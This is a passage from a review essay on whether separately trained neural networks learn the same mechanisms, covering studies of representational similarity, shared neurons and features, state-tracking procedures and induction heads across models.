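The last premise fails for the BERT copies that relied on something close to word-matching. The difficulty of the easiest method that gives the right answers on the test limits the number of mechanisms.

### A proof for minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems. They measure how hard a task is for a given layer by $m$, the smallest number of neurons the layer can use for the network to reach a certain loss. A ReLU neuron counts as used if some of the task's inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer responds to it.

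Suppose a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers. Each used neuron creates a fold at the inputs where it switches on, and a linear map cannot remove a fold. The two networks' folds must therefore coincide, so their used neurons correspond one to one, apart from rescaling. If the task requires at least $m$ of a layer's $d$ neurons, the share with a counterpart in the other network is at least $m/d$. For example, if the task requires at least 700 of 1,000 neurons, at least 70% have a counterpart.

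A further theorem extends a match at one late layer back through the earlier layers. It requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant neurons. It also excludes certain exceptional weights, which would have probability zero if weights were drawn at random from the whole space. Training does not draw weights at random, so it could favour these exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should, but they list the question as open.

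They also prove a version for approximate matches, in which the permitted error can grow at every step backwards. If the error can double at each of five layers, the squared error in their bound grows by a factor of $4^5$, or 1,024. They have not yet calculated these factors for real networks.

The theorems are an advance on the informal principle, but they depend less on task difficulty than the principle suggests. They assume that the networks already match at some late layer, and Nielsen and colleagues' image classifiers showed that success on the same task does not guarantee this. Also, $m$ counts the neurons a task needs, and two quite different solutions could both need 700.

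We do not know whether real networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that most neurons in a typical layer may well be used, because larger language models keep achieving lower loss, so the extra capacity must help. This evidence is indirect, and they propose more direct tests, such as removing neurons or narrowing a layer until performance falls.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

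*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single image. Such a network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The image therefore shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can draw each hidden neuron's activations in the same way to see how the network builds up the image.

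One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose some as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parents' networks to produce the next 15, occasionally adding neurons. Visitors had no set target, and one line of descent happened to lead to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error. Training lasted 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels.

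The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their hidden neurons have different activation patterns. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. It has only 24 distinct activation patterns. The trained network has many more, most of them irregular patches, and the two sides of the face do not become symmetrical until the output layer.

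Changing one weight at a time showed the same contrast. In the evolved network, changing some single weights makes the skull open its mouth or wink, but in the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the image and breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a "fractured entangled representation", because it handles one regularity in several separate places and mixes features that should be independent. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation".

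Kumar and colleagues tested whether trained networks seem disordered only because one looks at single neurons instead of combinations of them. The disorder remained when they recombined the neurons in each layer and when they changed many weights together in random directions. They also found it in networks that use only ReLU, and in copies of a Picbreeder butterfly and apple.

The evidence covers only three images, and the researchers judged largely by eye that one set of patterns is orderly and another is not. They also chose which weight changes to print, although they published the full set. Two pictures that look the same may also differ slightly in colour. Still, the hidden patterns differ so much that small errors in the output are unlikely to explain the difference.

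The main problem with using this experiment against the argument from hard tasks is that its two networks came from different search methods. Universality is usually a claim about runs of gradient descent, and the experiment does not show that two such runs would differ from each other. It does count against the premise that training favours the simplest mechanism. Both networks had the same architecture, so the evolved solution was available to gradient descent, which settled on a more complicated one. A defender could reply that training favours some other kind of simplicity, such as small weights, but would then have to explain why that kind should lead different networks to the same mechanism.

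Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning is responsible. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th steps of its evolution, well before any image resembled a skull, and later images inherited it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced much larger networks than the originals when it was given a fixed Picbreeder image as its target. The fixed target may therefore matter more than gradient descent.

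Two networks that draw the same image can also behave differently once training resumes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained such networks further on only part of the image. For example, they used the pixels around the skull's mouth to train each network to open the mouth and then close it, 30 times in a row. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the face drawn by the trained network gradually degraded.

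A simpler case in the same study helps explain why. The slopes of $y=|x|$ on either side of zero differ only in sign. A network can store the slope once, as $k$ in $y=k|x|$, or store the left and right sides separately. Suppose further training uses only positive numbers and changes the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back. A network with a single $k$ can move the left side along with the right and bring both back. In a network that stores the sides separately, nothing ties the left side to the right, and the left side drifts.

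Most of the new target images came from changing one weight in the evolved network, which gave that network an obvious advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model produce new targets, including a skull with a smaller nose. The evolved network still forgot less, though not every target worked equally well. When they painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a lot. Adding spare neurons to the evolved network also made it forget more. This is a reason for caution about the capacity premise, because gradient descent may use extra capacity to build new and less orderly parts.

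### Two ways to follow a shuffle

The skull experiment compares two networks from different sources. Researchers need many runs on one task to find out how many mechanisms ordinary training produces. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) provides such runs. Its transformers read a series of permutations, such as successive shuffles of five objects, and report the arrangement after each one.

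The researchers listed four procedures that a transformer might use. The table compares how many layers each would need for eight permutations.

| Procedure | How it works | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies the permutations one at a time | 7 |
| Parallel | Combines them all at once | A fixed number, whatever the length |
| Associative | Combines neighbours, then pairs of neighbours, and so on | 3 |
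| Parity-associative | Finds the parity at once, then the rest associatively | A fixed number for parity, 3 for the rest |

Parity, meaning whether the combined permutation is even or odd, is easy to compute because the network only has to determine whether the series contains an odd number of odd permutations. With five objects, parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements.

Li and colleagues worked out what pattern each procedure would produce in the network's activations. They trained probes to read the arrangement and the parity from each layer. They also ran a network on two series that differed only in the first permutation, copied the activations for the first few positions from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted towards that of the run they had copied from. If the network works associatively, the effect of the first permutation reaches the second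 position after one layer, the fourth after two and the eighth after three. The number of positions they must copy to change the answer therefore doubles with each layer. A network that computes parity early gives a mixed pattern, because its parity reaches the final position sooner than the rest of the answer.

The researchers consistently found either the associative or the parity-associative procedure in models of different sizes, architectures and kinds of pretraining. They found no evidence of the sequential or parallel procedure, even where a transformer could in theory have implemented it. This supports the premise that training reaches only a few of the possible mechanisms. If the associative and parity-associative procedures are the only outcomes, and each run has probability $p$ of learning the associative one, two independent runs will share a mechanism with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$,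 which is never below 0.5.

But the task did not determine which of the two mechanisms a model would learn. Li and colleagues describe the outcome as highly stochastic, and they could steer it by first training the model on another task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity.

How serious this is depends on the level of description. Both procedures combine permutations in a hierarchy, so a coarse description covers both, much as McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition covers Clock and Pizza. The difference still matters in practice, because the parity-associative version seems hard for models to learn robustly, and which mechanism a model learned sometimes greatly affected its accuracy on long series. Long series are therefore a good behavioural test, and agreement on short series is not a substitute for it.

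### Hard tasks and broad tasks

A defender of the argument can reply that both experiments use narrow tasks. Drawing one skull is also easy, since the network has to learn only 65,536 colours. But the permutation task is hard in a precise sense, because with five or more objects, researchers can translate a whole family of other problems into it, including evaluating logical expressions. It still left two solutions, so the defender has to argue that a task's breadth, rather than its difficulty, is what leaves only one.

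Breadth might help because a network that must do many things benefits from reusing its parts. Kumar and colleagues consider this possibility, asking what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. At some point the network might reorganize around the symmetry that all skulls share, or it might keep adding separate patches and only become more accurate. They leave the experiment to future work.

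Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals each time. GPT-4 gets such questions right, but we can't tell from its outputs alone whether it learned one general way of adding or was trained on enough examples involving both stationery and birds.

The effect of breadth on the number of mechanisms depends on this reuse. Huh and colleagues are right that adding a task can only shrink the set of weights that succeed at everything. But suppose that a broad task consists of ten skills, and that training can produce each skill in two equally likely ways. If the skills share nothing, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and two runs will match on all ten skills only about 0.1% of the time. If one shared part serves all ten, there may be just two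 mechanisms. Broad training makes two runs more likely to learn the same mechanism only to the extent that networks learn shared parts, and the skull experiment gives some reason to doubt that they always do. Other pressures may help, such as noise in the weights, which favours a single similarity structure in linear networks.

A fair test would train many networks from scratch on increasingly broad tasks. For example, researchers could train language models on text about one subject, then ten, then a hundred, keeping the architecture fixed. They would have to control for the amount of text, because a fixed total leaves less for each subject as subjects are added. They would then choose pairs of models that agree equally well, on unfamiliar sentences as well as ordinary ones, and use interventions to compare how the models carry out a shared skill, such as making a verb agree with its subject.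 The method should first be tested on networks known to work differently, to confirm that it can distinguish them. If broader tasks leave fewer solutions, the share of pairs with the same mechanism should rise as the tasks broaden. A second series, with larger models and the same text, would test the capacity premise.

Each existing study covers part of this design. Sun and Toneva studied broadly trained language models, and the GPT-2 and Pythia families still mostly seemed to differ in mechanism. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, although the two families also differ in design and training data. No study or theory establishes how much broader the training would have to be to leave only one solution.

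Huang and colleagues (2025), whom Yamins and Nayebi cite in support of their theory, trained recurrent networks from different seeds and found that harder tasks made the way activations change over time more similar but made the weights more different. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the difference in weights to reordering, rescaling and redundant or unused neurons. That is plausible, but their backward-working theorem assumes that networks have no redundant neurons, so if this explanation is right, the theorem may not apply to the networks they cite.

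They also cite Thobani and colleagues (2025), who compared image classifiers trained from different seeds. A linear map predicted one network's activations from another's accurately before each nonlinear step and much less accurately after it. This repeated fall and recovery in similarity fits the theory, but the study did not vary how hard or broad the task was. For language models, they cite Wolfram and Schein (2025), who found similar activation patterns at corresponding depths in several dozen models.

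Similar activations are not enough to show that models share a mechanism. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment between models does not even establish what their activations represent. To establish that, researchers also need to know how later parts of each model use the activations.

Convergence also appears to be uneven within a single broad task. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that the two kinds of model represented common English words more similarly than rare ones. The results fit a pattern in which the noise in a word's representation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer has ten times the noise.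 Fehlauer and colleagues found the same unevenness when they compared outputs. Two models trained on the same broad range of text may therefore have converged on its common parts but still handle the rare ones differently.

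## What studies of universal representations and circuits compared

Much of the recent evidence for universality comes from comparing the activations of pairs of networks that cannot be behaviourally equivalent, because one takes images as input and the other takes text. These studies use outputs only to judge how good each network is at its own task. Other studies compare neurons, features or circuits, usually in language models. Researchers call positive results of all these kinds "universal", although they concern different levels of sameness.

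### Shared nearest neighbours

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main measure was the overlap between nearest neighbours. Take $n$ photographs with captions. For each photograph $i$, researchers use the image model's activations to find the $k$ most similar photographs, $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$, and the language model's activations to find the $k$ most similar captions, $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

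$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\rvert}{k}$$

With $k=10$, a photograph whose two sets share three members scores 0.3.

Networks A and C from the first section compute the same function, but they would not get a perfect score on this measure either, because the tabby cat's nearest neighbour is the black cat in A and the truck in C.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places. They counted a classification task as solved if a simple classifier trained on a model's activations reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. Models that solved more of the 19 tasks had more similar sets of nearest neighbours for the photographs. However, 60 of the models were ResNets trained on a wide range of datasets, many of them synthetic, so the weaker models may have differed from one another partly because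 of their training data.

The comparison between images and text used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and three families of language models. The score for each pair of models was the highest found when comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other. Language models that predicted text better had representations that matched those of the image models more closely, in a roughly linear trend.

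The highest score was only 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues did not settle whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference. They had also tried CKA and found a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They preferred nearest neighbours because CKA also depends on how a model places unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, relative to each other. This is reasonable, but they chose the measure after seeing CKA's result, so the trend needed an independent check.

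### Correcting for the size of the models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated networks can appear more alike just because they are larger. Layer width is part of the problem. If two representations are independent random numbers, with $n$ inputs and $d$ neurons each, their linear CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. The effect is smaller for real activations, which are less random, but Gröger and colleagues found it in real networks too. The nearest-neighbour score is much less vulnerable, because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of width.

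Keeping only the maximum score also inflates the results for deeper models, because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600, and the best of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by working out what the same procedure would report if the networks had nothing in common:

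1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, $T$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle at every layer, and find the maximum again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of all the maximums exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that anything up to the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

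$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a CKA of 0.60 falls to 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, while a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 falls only to about 0.14 if the threshold is 0.02.

They applied the calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures. Before calibration, linear CKA rose with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores did not rise systematically with model size. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

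The calibration is a clear improvement, but it only tests whether two representations are more alike than unrelated ones would be. Two models that did little more than separate animals from buildings could pass that test. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how large a similarity score should be.

### Structure and distance

The contrasting results from nearest neighbours and CKA are hard to interpret because the two measures differ in two ways. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) separated these differences with a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each network, they connected all 1,024 inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total length.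 Each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common.

This global score also rose with model size after calibration and was above chance for all 204 pairs. Its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. But the global score is partly local and overlaps with the nearest-neighbour score by construction, because the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Each link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links join nearest neighbours.

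The researchers then required distances to agree as well. They gave each shared link a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log D_X-\log D_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two networks, adjusted for overall scale. Here $\tau$ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold above. The table gives the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10%, and the share of each original score that remained.

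| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight of the example link | Neighbour score left | Tree score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall was inevitable, because a lower tolerance penalizes every mismatch more. The rise in similarity with model size also flattened, which is more informative. As models improve, they seem to become more similar in which inputs they group together, but much less so in how far apart they place those inputs.

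### Broad categories and fine detail

The number of pictures also affects what counts as a neighbour. Among 1,024 pictures, both models may match a car with other vehicles because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose for the image model and captions that name the same make of car for the language model. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two models of the same kind remained stable as the collection grew. Agreement between image and language models also remained stable when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

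They also found that the trend with language ability levels off for recent models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between similarity to an image model and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference. Accuracy on mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with similarity.

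Herbst and colleagues make a good case that the trend continues, but they used 1,024 pictures at a time, so they did not test the finer distinctions that concerned Koepke and colleagues. In their comparisons on Wikipedia, the best match between an image model and a language model was only 0.143, compared with 0.538 between two image models and about 0.5 between two language models.

High alignment also does not require a large model. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) found that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models 660 times larger. The paper also contains a theorem that separately trained models can learn the same representation up to a rotation under ideal conditions.

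### Matching neurons and features

If networks recognize the same attributes but weight them differently, they should agree about which objects are neighbours but not about the distances between them. Bangachev and colleagues propose a statistical model of this kind, in which each object has a short list of attributes. Objects that share many attributes are close together in every good network, although the exact distances vary. If this is right, researchers should be able to find matching features in different networks.

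The strictest search for universal representations looks for matching neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of universality, which it compares to Marr's levels: the same input–output behaviour, the same algorithm, the same information in the representations, and the same specialized components. It mainly tests for the last, using GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seeds.

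"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" matched each neuron in one model with the neuron in each of four other models whose activations correlated with it best over 100 million tokens. It then repeated the search after replacing the other models' neurons with random mixtures of neurons in the same layer. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation in the first search minus its best in the second, averaged over the four models. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.80 with real neurons and 0.25 with mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.55.

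Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, or about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in a Pythia model and about 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues say that there is no principled threshold. However, the compared models had the same architecture and training data, which should make matches more likely. The neurons above the threshold were usually easy to interpret. For example, one activates when the previous token contains a comma, and another activates in medical text.

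This is strong evidence against universality at the level of single neurons, but features can be spread over many neurons. To look for such features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Bangachev and colleagues found that representations made of these features were typically more similar across models than the original activations were.

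In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Pythia, a Transformer, with Mamba, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running state, as a GRU does. Both models had learned from the same text and had a similar number of parameters. For each Pythia feature, they found the most strongly correlated Mamba feature over a million tokens. For comparison, they repeated the search in a Pythia model trained from another seed and in a second sparse autoencoder trained on the original Pythia model.

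| Where they looked for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Second dictionary for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Pythia model from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Even two dictionaries for the same network did not match perfectly, so a match of 0.74 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. Changing the architecture seems to have lowered the match only slightly more than changing the seed did. When Wang and colleagues compared neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

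Taking the best of many scores is a problem here too. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each match was chosen from about 590,000 candidates in Mamba, compared with about 295,000 in the other Pythia model, which gives Mamba some advantage. The best matches were also mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single token. Features with more complex meanings usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders find only some of a network's features, and that the ones they miss may differ more between models.

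### The same feature, put to different uses

A correlation between two features shows that they activate on the same inputs, but not how later layers use them. Suppose two language models each have a feature for medical text. One model uses it to make drug names more likely, and the other uses it to make slang less likely. The features could have a correlation of 1 and still belong to different mechanisms.

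The same applies to whole representations, as with the two networks that had identical last-digit neurons but different readouts. Landau and Keren support their argument about what activations represent with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a system sees either a dog or a horse in poor light, correlation alone cannot show whether the state represents a dog or "a dog or a badly lit horse".

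Gurnee and colleagues examined what neurons do as well as what activates them. They used the weights to identify neurons that make a particular set of tokens more or less likely, such as one that suppresses numbers between 1700 and 2050. They also found neurons that effectively turn on or off an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. To show that a matched pair of features plays the same role, researchers would still have to change each feature in its own network and compare the effects.

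### Induction heads

Induction heads, among the best-known candidates for a universal circuit, help a language model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, the model predicts B. For example, after reading "The cat sat on the mat", it tends to complete a second "The cat" with "sat on the mat".

In a Transformer, the circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The first head records at each position which token came before it, so B's position holds the information that A preceded B. When A appears again, the second head uses that information to attend to B's position and raise B's score.

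Mamba has no attention heads, but it can also continue repeated patterns, predicting token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. To find out how, Wang and colleagues replaced some of its activations with those from a text in which A or B was a different token, and measured how much the score for B changed. The running state in layer 17 mattered most. An operation that mixes neighbouring tokens combines A and B, and the result enters that state one position after B. When A appears again, the model uses the stored pair to predict B.

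Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, because both associate B with the token before it and retrieve it later. The components and timing differ, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively. It is also unclear how surprising the agreement is, because the task itself may rule out most alternatives at this level of description. Mamba cannot look back at earlier tokens, so it has to store some link between A and B before A returns.

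Even among Transformers, models may depend on induction heads to different degrees. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports switching off all the induction heads in three models that were learning patterns in artificial sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also fell sharply in a model with 3 billion parameters, but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. The largest model may have had another way to do part of the task, or the researchers may have missed some of its induction heads.

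The term "induction head" can also hide differences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) acknowledges that researchers first used it loosely, for "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms" that tended to occur together. Researchers who identify a head by where it attends or which token it promotes are testing the function of one component. Two heads could pass that test and still find the right position by different steps.

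The table sorts the main studies by what they compared. "Supported" means the study provides evidence for sameness at that level, at least for the models it covered.

| Study | Yardstick | Level of sameness supported | Level not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Shared nearest neighbours | Similarity structure, weakly between images and text | Algorithm and circuits |
| Gröger and colleagues | Similarity scores calibrated against shuffled pairs | Which inputs are neighbours | Algorithm and circuits |
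| You and colleagues | Shared neighbours and tree links, with and without distances | Which inputs are linked, with much weaker agreement on distances | Algorithm and circuits |
| Koepke and colleagues | Shared neighbours in collections of up to 15 million | Broad categories | Algorithm and circuits |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Correlated activations of single neurons | Components, for 1–5% of neurons | The whole algorithm |
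| Wang and colleagues, features | Correlated sparse-autoencoder features | Features, especially simple ones | How later layers use the features |
| Wang and colleagues, induction | Replaced activations | Algorithm, described coarsely | Exact agreement between the circuits' steps |
| *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* | Accuracy after switching off heads | Reliance on the same type of component | Whether the heads work by the same steps |
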